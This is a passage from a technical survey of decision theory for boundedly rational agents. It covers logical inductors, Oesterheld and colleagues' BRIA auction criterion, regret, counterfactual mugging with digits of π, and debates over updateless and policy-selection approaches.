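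The restriction to a finite list is serious. Suppose a button gives an electric shock every time, and the agent has infinitely many embedders, one for each n, on which the button shocks it n times and then pays 1 forever. However many shocks the agent has had, some embedder still fits its experience and predicts that the next press will pay, so the agent keeps pressing. A penalty for more complicated embedders might help, but this is only a suggestion. The theory also treats each day's choice separately, so it doesn't cover plans that run over several days. It assumes that each day's payoff is available to the market by the next day, but in the running example the agent would have to wait longer and longer.

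The original paper on the theory claimed to prove that an agent that maximises its expected payoff in a given embedder does at least as well as every rule on its list. The proof wrongly assumes that mixing two actions with the same expected payoff gives that payoff too. Suppose the agent gets 1 if it makes the same move as its opponent and 0 otherwise, and the opponent chooses left or right with the same probabilities as the agent. Always going left gives an expected payoff of 1, and so does always going right, but choosing each half the time gives only 0.5. An agent following the original version of the theory splits its choices evenly between equally good actions, so it gets 0.5 on average.

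The theorem still fails if the agent breaks ties differently. Suppose a predictor works out which of two boxes this particular agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which makes it worth $10 to the agent even when it is empty. The agent takes each box about half the time and earns about $5 on average, because the money is always in the box it leaves. Always taking the plain box would earn about $500 on average in the same situation. The agent can correctly calculate that it would have done better with the other box, but it can't profit from this, because the predictor follows the same calculation.

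One can exclude problems like this by requiring that the agent never do better by optimising for some other embedder. As of September 2018, it was an open question whether the theory always performs well under this restriction. One attempted proof and two attempted counterexamples had failed.

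## Learning choices directly from reward

The agents in the previous section needed an expected payoff for every option, including the ones they rejected. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a theory of choice that doesn't need these numbers. Their agent assigns no probabilities to sentences, and the problem doesn't have to define the reward an untaken option would have given. The theory assumes that the agent learns each day's reward before its next choice.

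The agent consults a list of hypotheses, which are rules for choosing what to do. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Caspar Oesterheld compares them to ten people advising a chess player who knows nothing about the game. One might recommend a knight move and estimate a 60% chance of winning. The player can check whether each person's moves do as well as that person claimed, but can't find out how a different move would have turned out.

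### Promises and tests

On day n, the agent chooses an option, estimates that its reward will be eₙ, and then receives the actual reward rₙ. A hypothesis h consists of a recommended option and a promise hₙ, the reward it predicts if the agent follows the recommendation. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, must meet two requirements.

One is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average. In the limit, as n grows,

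((e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (eₙ − rₙ))/n ≤ 0.

This doesn't constrain the agent's choices. An agent passes if it bets on the digit of π every day and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1, because its estimates and its rewards both average 0.5.

The other requirement, coverage, limits when the agent may turn down a hypothesis. The agent rejects h on day n if h promises more than the agent's own estimate, so that hₙ > eₙ. It may do this on finitely many days for no reason. To do it infinitely often, it must have tested h and found that h breaks its promises. A test set M for h is a set of days on which the agent took the option that h recommended. The record of h up to day n is

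Σ (rₖ − hₖ),

where the sum runs over the days k in M up to day n. The agent covers h if it rejects h only finitely often, or if the record of h on the days of rejection falls towards minus infinity.

A BRIA has to cover every hypothesis on a given list, such as all those computable within a certain time. It doesn't have to test a hypothesis that never promises more reward than the BRIA already expects.

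Oesterheld and colleagues show why the simpler rule of trying different policies and following the ones with the highest average reward fails. Suppose the agent's reward is whatever number it picks. On odd days it can pick 0.2 or 0.4, and on even days 0.6 or 0.9. A good policy always takes the larger number. A bad one takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the larger number. If the agent tests the good policy only on odd days and the bad one only on even days, it will follow the bad policy, because that one averages 0.6 and the good one 0.4.

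Promises prevent this mistake because the agent compares each reward with a promise made for the same day. A hypothesis that recommends the larger number can promise 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days. It keeps its promise in every test, so the agent can't reject it indefinitely. The agent could also avoid the bias by choosing at random which policy to test, as in a medical trial, but it would need a source of randomness independent of the problem.

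### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account in a virtual currency, and the agent holds an auction every day:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or all the money in its account if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the day's reward.
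4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance.

Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, so that no run of bad luck excludes it forever. But the combined allowance for all hypotheses must average zero per day in the long run. For example, the i-th hypothesis could receive 1/(n × i²) on day n.

In the running example, suppose there are just two hypotheses. Sure recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. Bold recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.9. Each starts with 2 units of money and receives an allowance of 0.1/n on day n. The 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th binary digits of π after the point are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the first four days go like this:

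| Day | Bold's money | Bold's bid | Sure's bid | The agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | the digit | 0 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | the digit | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.60 | the sure payment | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.60 | the sure payment | 0.6 |

The agent would have earned 1 by betting on day 4, but it doesn't see this, and not betting doesn't count as a mistake under the criterion.

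Sure gets back what it pays whenever it wins, so it never runs out of money. Bold has only its allowance until day 32, when it has just over 0.6 and wins again. If that day's digit is 0, Bold loses nearly everything and can't win again until about day 12,700. If the digit is 1, Bold has about 1 unit and can bid 0.9 the next day. But each win costs Bold at least 0.6 and brings in 0.5 on average, assuming the digits behave like coin tosses, so it loses at least 0.1 per bet on average. Its starting money and allowances total about 3.4 units over the first million days, so it can expect to make no more than about 34 bets in that time.

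The same accounting works for any list of hypotheses. Suppose all the accounts start at zero. Money enters as allowances and rewards and leaves as winning bids, and no account can go below zero. The winning bids can therefore exceed the rewards by at most the total allowances. With allowances of 1/(n × i²), that total is about 24 units over the first million days, or 0.000024 a day. The winning bids are the agent's estimates, so the agent doesn't overestimate in the limit.

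The auction also ensures coverage. If the agent rejects a hypothesis, that hypothesis promised more than the winning bid, so it must have had too little money to bid the full amount it promised. If this happens infinitely often, the hypothesis must have lost an unlimited amount, because its allowances add up to an unlimited total. It can lose money only by winning auctions and then earning less than it bid, so its record falls towards minus infinity.

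### Why the agent settles on the sure payment

The agent's behavior also follows from the two requirements, without the auction. Sure always keeps its promise, so its record is 0 on every test set. A BRIA can reject such a hypothesis only finitely often, so from some day on the agent's estimate is at least 0.6. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.6 in the limit. If it can't predict the digits, betting on a share s of the days gives an average of 0.6 − 0.1s, so s must go to zero.

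A similar argument shows that a BRIA learns to take 10 in the 5-and-10 problem. Following a hypothesis that recommends 10 and promises a payoff of 1 always yields that payoff, whatever the other hypotheses predict.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Every deterministic, logically omniscient agent fails when choosing between a certain reward of 1/2 and an alternative that gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's own program picks the 1/2.

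Suppose a BRIA faces this offer every day. The alternative is worth 1 only on days when the agent's program picks the 1/2, so the agent gets 0 whenever it takes the alternative. A hypothesis that promises 1 for the alternative therefore loses its whole bid every time it wins.

If a hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises a reward of 1/2, the promise is always correct. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's average reward must be at least 1/2 in the limit. The agent can achieve this only if the share of days on which it takes the alternative goes to zero.

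The theory avoids the contradiction by not assigning a value to the option the agent turns down. Oesterheld and colleagues call the offer extreme and unrealistic, but they point out that games have the same features: each player tries to predict what the other will do, and may have a reason to prove the other's prediction wrong.

### Guaranteed and pseudorandom payoffs

The argument about the certain 1/2 applies much more widely. Let g be a fixed nondecreasing function, and call a hypothesis efficiently computable if a program can produce its recommendation and promise on day n in at most a constant times g(n) steps. Suppose that on each day n some option pays at least Lₙ if the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify this option and compute Lₙ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA covering all efficiently computable hypotheses then has an average reward of at least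 (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n in the limit. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₙ. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often.

So nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that can efficiently find a way to refuse. The theorem also covers Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs the agent's own program. Taking only the closed box then guarantees the large sum, because the predictor will have foreseen that choice, so a BRIA learns to take only that box. A weaker predictor that can't foresee the agent's tests removes this guarantee, and the agent can then find in tests that taking both boxes pays more and switch to that, as Garrabrant's exploring agent does.

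A second theorem concerns payoffs that are not guaranteed. Let y₁, y₂, … be the payoffs from some option, and let μ₁, μ₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. The payoffs are pseudorandom with means μ₁, μ₂, … if no program with a given time limit can pick out in advance an infinite set of days on which the average of yₙ − μₙ fails to approach zero. The time limit must be long enough to run the agent, because otherwise the agent might test a good hypothesis only on days when that hypothesis will do badly.

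If the agent's payoffs from this option are pseudorandom in this sense, its average reward in the limit is at least the average of the means. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises slightly less than the mean, such as 0.49 for a digit worth 0.5. After 10,000 tests, its rewards should exceed its promises by about 100, with a typical chance variation of 50. After a million tests, the expected surplus is 10,000 and the typical variation only 500. The record therefore can't fall towards minus infinity, so the agent must stop rejecting the hypothesis. The same holds for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the agent's estimates can't stay any fixed amount below 0.5.

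Together, the two theorems cover a sure payment that changes from day to day. Suppose it alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. Always taking it earns an average of 0.45, and always betting on the digit earns 0.5. A BRIA's estimate must eventually be at least 0.6 on the days when the payment is 0.6 and almost 0.5 on the others, so its average reward is at least 0.55. It can earn this only by taking the 0.6 and betting on the digit on nearly all the other days. No single hypothesis has to recommend this combination, because each hypothesis has to do well only on the days when it makes a high promise.

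### The computing it takes

The auction takes little more computation than running the hypotheses. The agent can give out its first allowances gradually, so that only finitely many hypotheses have money on a given day. It then has to run only those hypotheses and find the highest bid. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to g(n), the agent needs time proportional to g(n) × q(n), where q grows without limit but can do so almost arbitrarily slowly. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld contrasts this with the logical induction algorithm, which has to search for prices at which its traders barely profit.

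The extra factor q can't be removed entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA covering every hypothesis computable in time proportional to g(n) can't itself run within that time if, on infinitely many days, it has at least two options and an estimate below 1.

Suppose it could. Then a hypothesis could run the agent's program within the same time limit. On each of those days, it would recommend an option the agent isn't going to take and promise a reward of 1. On all other days, it would promise 0. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it, so it wouldn't be a BRIA. The agent can cover only hypotheses that need less computing than it does, however large its budget.

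### Regret

Most research on repeated choices of this kind judges an agent by its regret. The agent has a list of experts, each of whom recommends an option every day. Its regret after n days is the total reward the best expert would have earned, minus the agent's own total. The usual aim is for average daily regret to go to zero. Oesterheld tells Filan that he finds this criterion compelling. For example, if one of the ten people advising the chess player is a grandmaster, the player should at least learn to do as well as the grandmaster.

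Calculating regret requires a payoff for every option the agent turned down. Suppose that in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the alternative counts as worth 1 on each day the agent takes the 1/2. An agent that takes the 1/2 on a share s of the days earns an average of s/2 a day. By this measure, it would have averaged 1/2 a day by always taking the 1/2, or s a day by always taking the alternative. Its average regret is therefore the larger of 1/2 and s, minus s/2, which is at least 1/4. An agent that alternates between the options achieves this minimum but earns only 1/4 a day on average. A BRIA averages 1/2 a day, and its average regret is 1/2.

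So no deterministic agent can bring its regret to zero in this problem, but a known algorithm can by randomizing its choices, as long as the environment can't predict them.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in this way. To predict one, an adversary would need to know the machine's exact state and every unpredictable input, such as a video stream. But they don't think a theory of rational choice should depend on being able to randomise. The isolated agent considered here could at best use pseudorandom numbers, which would work only against a weak enough environment.

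They also object that an agent can sometimes minimise its regret only by minimising its reward. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent takes option A. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more.

| p | A pays | B pays | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
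| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret learns to take B and earns 0.25. If a deterministic agent takes A, p is 1, so A guarantees it 0.75. A BRIA must therefore earn at least 0.75 on average in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice in Newcomb's problem is controversial, but they don't want a criterion that requires an agent to earn as little as possible.

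### Two agents in a game

In a game, each player's environment contains the other player. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma every day, earning 0.7 each if both cooperate and 0.3 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Agents that minimise regret learn to defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. A BRIA that plays against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate. The two always make the same move, so when the BRIA follows a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1, it earns only 0.3.

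When the agents aren't copies, the criterion allows many outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to any long-run pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. In this example, each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting.

In the proof's cooperative case, both agents estimate a reward of, say, 0.6 and cooperate on a randomly chosen 95% of days. On each of the other days, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.6 while the other defects. These hypotheses earn at most 0.3 in their tests, so the agent may keep rejecting them. Both agents average at least 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, so neither overestimates its reward.

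This construction exposes a weakness in the coverage requirement. Defecting would earn a reward of 1 on the days when the other agent cooperates, but the agent never tests defecting on those days. The hypotheses can't predict when the other agent will cooperate, so they can't restrict their promises to those days. The two agents also need to coordinate their schedules, and the proof builds in this coordination. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that the agents in his experiments generally learned to defect, though they used fairly simple hypotheses. He is unsure whether cooperation can arise without tuning the two agents to be almost exact copies.

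### Limits of the theory

BRIAs are myopic, meaning they learn to maximise only the current day's reward. In an example Oesterheld gives Filan, a BRIA learns to take a blue box that gives a high reward today but lowers the agent's rewards for the next thousand days. Oesterheld suggests that one could instead pay the winner of each auction the discounted rewards of all later days, in instalments. But a hypothesis with a plan for the next hundred days would then have to bid less, because a bad hypothesis might outbid it on day 50 and ruin the plan.

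The theory also guarantees good behaviour only in the limit. Bounded optimality, a rival approach, is to use the best program within given computing limits. This avoids the delay, but such a program is generally hard to find. How quickly a BRIA learns depends on how soon it gives money to a good hypothesis and how much it gives to the others. If it funds every hypothesis generously, it finds the good ones early but follows bad ones for longer.

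Even in the limit, a BRIA keeps making bad choices, though on a shrinking share of days. A logical inductor can test a new trader by giving it a tiny stake, which hardly changes any prices. Oesterheld points out that advice about what to do is harder to test. A person can check a prediction without acting on it, but has to exercise more to find out whether advice to exercise more is right. So if a hypothesis recommends something disastrous and keeps predicting a high reward for it, the agent will do it again from time to time.

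A BRIA's estimates also give it much less information than a set of probabilities would. It makes one estimate a day, for the option it takes, and that estimate may stay too low forever, like the cooperating agents' estimate of 0.6. Suppose the agent had to name, each day, the highest price it would pay for a share worth 1 if a coin lands heads. Oesterheld tells Filan that it would learn to name 1/2 on nearly all days but would also name every other price infinitely often. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether one can strengthen their criterion to imply the kind of coherence that a logical inductor's prices have in the limit. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that explores pseudorandomly.

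## Choosing a policy before doing the mathematics

The agents described so far act on whatever mathematics they have learned by the time they choose. In the running example, this matches what they would have planned beforehand, because the payoff after each result depends only on what the agent does after that result.

In some problems, the payoff after one result also depends on what the agent would have done after another. The updateless position is that in such problems the agent should choose its policy before it learns the result, and keep to it afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, list this idea as one of two recent insights in decision theory. The other concerns logical counterfactuals, claims about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different.

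### A mugging with a digit of π

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. The digit is an 8, so Omega asks for the money.

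| What the agent knows | Value of paying if the digit is even | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | $4,950 | $0 |
| The digit is even | −$100 | $0 |
| The digit is odd | $10,000 | $0 |

The first figure is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. Paying is the better policy as long as the agent assigns a probability below 10,000/10,100, or about 99%, to the digit being even. Once the agent has computed that the digit is 8, its probability exceeds this threshold, so an agent that acts on the result refuses to pay. Omega predicts this refusal, so the same agent gets nothing when a digit is odd. If Omega makes the offer for 1,000 different digits, half of them even, an agent that always pays loses $50,000 and gains $5,000,000, while an agent that acts on each result neither loses nor gains anything.

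Now suppose the agent hasn't computed the digit and can write the program that will deal with Omega. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that all that matters about this program is whether it pays when asked. Writing it therefore amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent willing to bet on digits of π should accept. But the program then has to pay even when the digit's value looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. So the agent seems to need a "logical prior" that never changes, and the post asks what that could be.

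An agent can also be consistent without paying. In sophisticated choice, the standard philosophical theory of planning over time, the agent predicts that it will refuse and plans accordingly, so it never breaks a plan. A commenter on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes this point, and another replies that such an agent would still rewrite itself to pay if it could do so before learning the result. The case for paying therefore rests on what the agent would want to become, not on showing that refusal is inconsistent.

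### What if the digit were different?

Unlike a coin flip, a digit of π could not have come out differently, so it is unclear what Omega is predicting when the digit is odd. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega edits the agent's program. If the program contains a routine that computes the digit and a line that pays when the result is even, Omega replaces the routine's result with "even" and runs the edited version. This introduces no contradiction, because the edited program is a different program.

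One commenter objects that there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if a false mathematical claim were true. The answer depends on how Omega edits the program, and a program can compute the same digit in several places. Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raise a similar problem about an agent that checks the digit for itself. They consider having Omega compare two proofs, one that the agent would pay if the digit were even and one that it would refuse, and believe the shorter one. But then an agent could lose money just because the digit has an unusually short proof.

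These details can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent computes the digit first and adopts the policy of paying only if it finds the digit is odd. If Omega's edit changes only what the agent learns later, the agent collects $10,000 when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even. That averages $5,000, or $50 more than always paying. If the edit also changes the first computation, the agent gets nothing.

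Omega can avoid the problem by predicting what the agent would do if told that the digit was even. That question has a definite answer, which Omega can find by running the agent's program on that input. Another solution is to use a predictor that doesn't know whether the digit is even, so it can consider both possibilities without imagining anything it knows to be false.

### Garrabrant's second obstacle

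*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* takes the second route. The agent uses a logical inductor with prices Pₙ, and the predictor uses a far more powerful one with prices Qₙ. Each day has a hidden bit bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent learns the bit before it acts, but the predictor learns it only much later. The agent takes 5 or 10, and its payoff is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ × 100 × Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 given bₙ = 0))/1000.

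The agent always receives the number it takes. If the bit is 1, it also receives a bonus of up to 100, which depends on how likely the predictor thinks it is that the agent would have taken 5 if the bit had been 0.

With an ordinary digit of π, such a powerful predictor would probably compute the digit before the agent did. Garrabrant therefore uses sentences that Peano arithmetic does not settle, assigns them random truth values and reveals those values to the two inductors at different times. This technically gives the agent outside information, but the bit stands in for a fact that the agent has computed and the predictor hasn't. Garrabrant also assumes that the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if it received a false bit.

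There are four policies. Leaving out exploration and the division by 1000, they pay:

| If the bit is 0, take | If the bit is 1, take | Payoff when the bit is 0 | Payoff when the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

The last policy is the best, but the agent learns to take 10 almost always and averages about 10. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, and its current action can't change that. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus. So in both cases, taking 10 gives 5 more than taking 5.

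Exploration doesn't help here. If the agent explores by taking 5 when the bit is 0, it receives 5 and no bonus. The bonus for being willing to do this comes only on days when the bit is 1, so the agent never sees taking 5 lead to the bonus.

The predictor is made this powerful to distinguish the problem from the earlier Newcomb-like one, in which the agent's own market couldn't predict exploration. If the bit were hidden from the agent too, the stronger predictor would foresee each time the agent took 5 to explore. Taking 5 would then average about 55 and taking 10 would average about 10, so the agent could learn from experience that 5 is better. The agent does worse in the actual problem because it knows the bit.

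Before such an agent learns the bit, it can work out that it will take 10 either way, and it would prefer to commit to taking 5 if the bit is 0. Garrabrant treats this wish to switch to a different decision theory as a serious defect. He also argues that the problem is common in ordinary life. People who have no secret sometimes refuse to answer a question, even when refusing hurts them socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players face the same problem, because the way they play weak hands affects how much they win with strong ones.

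### No earlier prior to return to

A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by keeping the prior it had before it learned the bit. In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff under that prior, then takes the action the policy assigns to the bit it has seen. With a prior of 1/2, that is the policy with an expected payoff of 57.5.

This works because a Bayesian agent's current beliefs are its prior conditioned on a list of things it has learned. It can remove or change an item on the list and work out what it would have believed instead. A logical inductor has no such list. Its traders do their own computing and trade on the results. If a trader computes a digit of π and buys shares, the price changes, but nothing records which computation caused the change or what the price would otherwise have been.

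Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, shows that universal inductors have the same difficulty. In these markets, traders bet on the bits of an unspecified sequence, and the prices reflect a particular theory only when conditioned on its theorems. The unconditioned prices still fail as a prior, because they change as the traders compute more. Given the first stretch of the binary digits of π, an early version of the market might assign a remote digit a probability of about 0.5, while a much later version will assign it a probability near 0 or 1 because its traders have computed the digit. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* traces the failure of one such scheme to a confusion between two kinds of ignorance. The scheme's agent does not update on which theory is true, but it does update on the results of computations.

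The agent could also go back to the prices from the first day, but a logical inductor's early prices may be nonsense.

### Thin priors

Benson-Tilsen describes the conflict between the earlier and later agent as a change in what the agent cares about. Before it computes the digit, it has to weigh what happens if the digit is odd against what happens if it is even. Afterwards, it gives one of those possibilities no weight. Even if its payoffs haven't changed, the trade-offs it is willing to make have changed, as if its goals were different. A stable agent would need what Benson-Tilsen calls a thin logical prior, which should meet four conditions:

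- Computing the prior more precisely must not bring in new mathematical facts, such as by lowering the probability of worlds in which a digit of π has the wrong value.
- The prior must give sensible estimates of what different policies would lead to.
- The agent must still be able to benefit from the results of later computations.
- The prior should be thin rather than small. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next.

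A small prior would make the agent stable only in the sense that it would keep doing whatever looked best at one moment, and nobody could say much else about its behaviour. Benson-Tilsen would accept a prior that people understood well and that was good enough for the agent to learn from later computations.

The first two conditions are in tension because estimating what a policy leads to takes mathematics, which the prior is supposed to leave out. Benson-Tilsen asks how one can think about thinking without doing any of it. Some facts can be built in at the start, and the agent will then refuse muggings that depend on them. Eisenstat's prior, in which theorems enter only through conditioning, seems to come closer to the first condition than a market does, but it extrapolates too poorly to satisfy the second. *Open problem* also considers that there may be no purely mathematical solution,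 because a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgment.

### Letting an early market choose

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) replaces a permanent prior with an early stage of the logical inductor. On day n, the agent looks up the market's prices from an earlier day f(n), where f grows more slowly than n. These prices give an estimated payoff for each policy on a list. Each policy is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate and runs it on today's prices. The post on predictable exploration used the same arrangement to let an agent learn what happens when others can foresee its actions.

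In the mugging, if the market of day f(n) can't yet predict the digit, it prices "the digit is even" at about 0.5, so it values the paying policy at $4,950 and selects it. By day n the agent knows the digit is even but pays anyway. The early market can also select a policy that uses later results when that is profitable, as in the running example.

The early market has to price sentences about a much later day. It can do this because large numbers can be written briefly, as with 1,000,000, which takes only 20 bits in binary. Demski also assumes a stronger logical inductor than usual, one that even traders with exponential computing time can't exploit, so that these early prices are good enough.

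The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it can't grow too fast. If the early market evaluates many policies at once and its estimates contain errors, the highest estimate will probably be too high. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can learn that the leading policies are overpriced and profit by betting against them, which corrects the prices.

Policy selection also helps when the agent is more powerful than the predictor. In a version of Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, the agent can simulate the predictor by day n and see whether the closed box is full, so it would take both the box and the smaller sum. The predictor may be able to foresee that the agent will take both, even if it can't follow the agent's whole calculation. But if the agent's policy comes from an early enough market, the predictor can compute that policy too. The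 early market then does best by choosing a policy that leaves the smaller sum.

### Too early or too late

Whether the agent pays depends on f. Suppose, for illustration, that the market has computed the first m digits of π by day m, and that f(n) is the square root of n. On day 1,000,000, the agent chooses its policy using prices from day 1,000. It pays if Omega asks about the 10,000th digit, because the market had not computed that digit by day 1,000. If Omega asks about the 500th digit and it is even, the agent refuses, because the market had already computed that digit by day 1,000.

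If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, the agent uses prices from about day 20, so it would pay for the 500th digit too. But the market has had very little time to learn by day 20, so its prices may lead the agent to choose a foolish policy for everything else. Under the same rule, the agent wouldn't use the prices of day 1,000 until day 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

Demski considers this a real trade-off. An agent that is willing to pay for digits that are easier to compute must also take more absurd possibilities seriously. He calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. In some cases, no stage of the market may be early enough. He imagines someone who builds agents to plant flowers and runs only those that will predictably plant them. Planting is a burden to the agent, but never existing would be worse. Once the agent is running, it has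 nothing to gain from planting. Judged by the early market, planting would be the better policy if the agent's existence were still uncertain, but its existence may be certain from the start if the axioms describe it.

Richard Ngo suggests in a comment that an even earlier market could decide how to use the early one, which would then decide how to use today's. Soto replies that adding levels gives more protection against learning too much but leaves more power with the least informed market. He argues that the problem has no general solution, because to know which facts to ignore, the agent must either have already thought about them, and so have updated on them, or have been lucky in its prior.

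*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs (5/10)* compares a mugging that depends on the trillionth digit of π with one that depends on the third, which is a 4. Paying seems right in the first case and silly in the second. To distinguish such cases, the post proposes that the agent consult its early beliefs, formed after thinking for a time proportional to the length of the question. The trillionth digit can be named in about a dozen symbols, which allows far too little time to compute it, so the agent pays. If Omega asks for money because 206,892,346 is even, the agent can see this at once from the last digit, so it refuses.

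An ordinary logical inductor can't answer questions in this way. On any day, its traders bet on only a limited set of sentences, and all the prices depend on one another. The post therefore arranges sentences in an infinite series of levels, with longer sentences at higher levels. Traders start at the lowest level with a limited amount of money, bet as they move up, and may use prices only from their own level or lower ones, on the same day or earlier. The agent then has to solve only finitely many finite problems to price one sentence.

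The restriction prevents traders from using the prices of long sentences to correct those of short ones, which blocks some of the arguments that would show that the agent's expectations are consistent over time. Traders who carry money to very high floors also have to wait a long time to get it back. The post concludes that early beliefs about extremely long sentences will inevitably be "total garbage", and that the agent should consult a later version of itself about them.

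The Troll Bridge problem, in which the troll punishes only exploratory crossings, seems to defeat policy selection for every f that keeps growing. Suppose the early market has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent will then cross only to explore, and the troll will blow up the bridge when it does. So if there is such a proof, its conclusion is true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. However slowly f grows, the early market eventually finds the proof, and the agent then stops crossing except to explore, even if it had been crossing safely.

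Demski says he hasn't checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubts it. Christiano suggests working out what happens if a trader with 90% of the money wants to cross. Demski replies that if the market becomes certain of each theorem as soon as someone proves it, the trader will go bankrupt immediately, though he agrees that the argument needs more checking.

### The case for using what one learns

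By June 2019, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski had come to doubt the aim itself. Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, and an agent that avoids it has to rely on beliefs with almost no guarantee of quality. Those beliefs would at least have to reflect how unreliable they are, so that the agent didn't commit too soon. He still favoured updateless choice for facts learned by observation, but it no longer seemed to him to make sense for mathematical facts. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently, and suggested designing agents that learn when to be updateless.

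His main example is a world with several such agents. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. An agent that commits first to driving straight forces an opponent who learns of this to swerve. If both agents reason like this, each tries to commit before thinking about the other, and they may crash. An agent that keeps thinking can use past experience to predict what its opponent will do.

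A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* therefore proposes being updateless about observations but updating on every computation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It loses money in muggings that depend on mathematical facts, but the commenter expects these to be rare and accepts the loss. An agent that foresees one could also bind itself in some other way, perhaps by building another agent. For an agent that makes no observations, the proposal means updating on everything.

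In reply, Soto doubts there is a sharp line between computing and observing. He also expects the structure of the mugging to appear in bargaining, where other agents may gain by exploiting what an agent has learned. Finally, he argues that an agent that plans to bind itself must decide how before it has thought much, which brings back the original problem. The commenter answers the first point by defining a computation as anything the agent calculates internally, and doesn't see how the bargaining example supports being updateless about mathematics.

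*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* gives an example without a mugger. Parties with different goals are building an AI together. They can agree now on how much weight it should give to each party's goals, but those weights will probably look wrong once the AI has worked out what is achievable. Or they can let the AI set the weights later, using a bargaining formula and the mathematics it has learned by then. The question is which they should do, or whether they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do now.

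How often such cases arise matters because an agent that chooses policies early does without information that would help in ordinary decisions. If this loses it $1 a day, it needs about one mugging every 4,950 days to break even. The agent also has to trust that Omega did not compute the digit beforehand and ask only because it was even. At these stakes, paying is a bad policy if the agent thinks there is more than a 99% chance that Omega has chosen an even digit. One suggested safeguard is for Omega to toss a real coin to decide whether odd or even counts as losing.

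In the same comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. He says they learn everything they can and then react as their earlier selves would have wanted, so learning can't harm them. Soto agrees with this definition, but says the agent still has to decide how much its actions should depend on what it learns. That decision depends on its prior, and agents with different priors may commit to incompatible policies.

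Some later proposals try to do without an early state of ignorance. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests defining the dependence between mathematical facts by the information that informal arguments for them share. An agent could then reason about what would have followed from a different digit even after computing the real one, though the post leaves checking the results against intuition as future work. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the updateless recommendations but justifies them as cooperation with one's past self. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several versions of updateless agents would preserve their own properties over time.

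### What would settle the dispute

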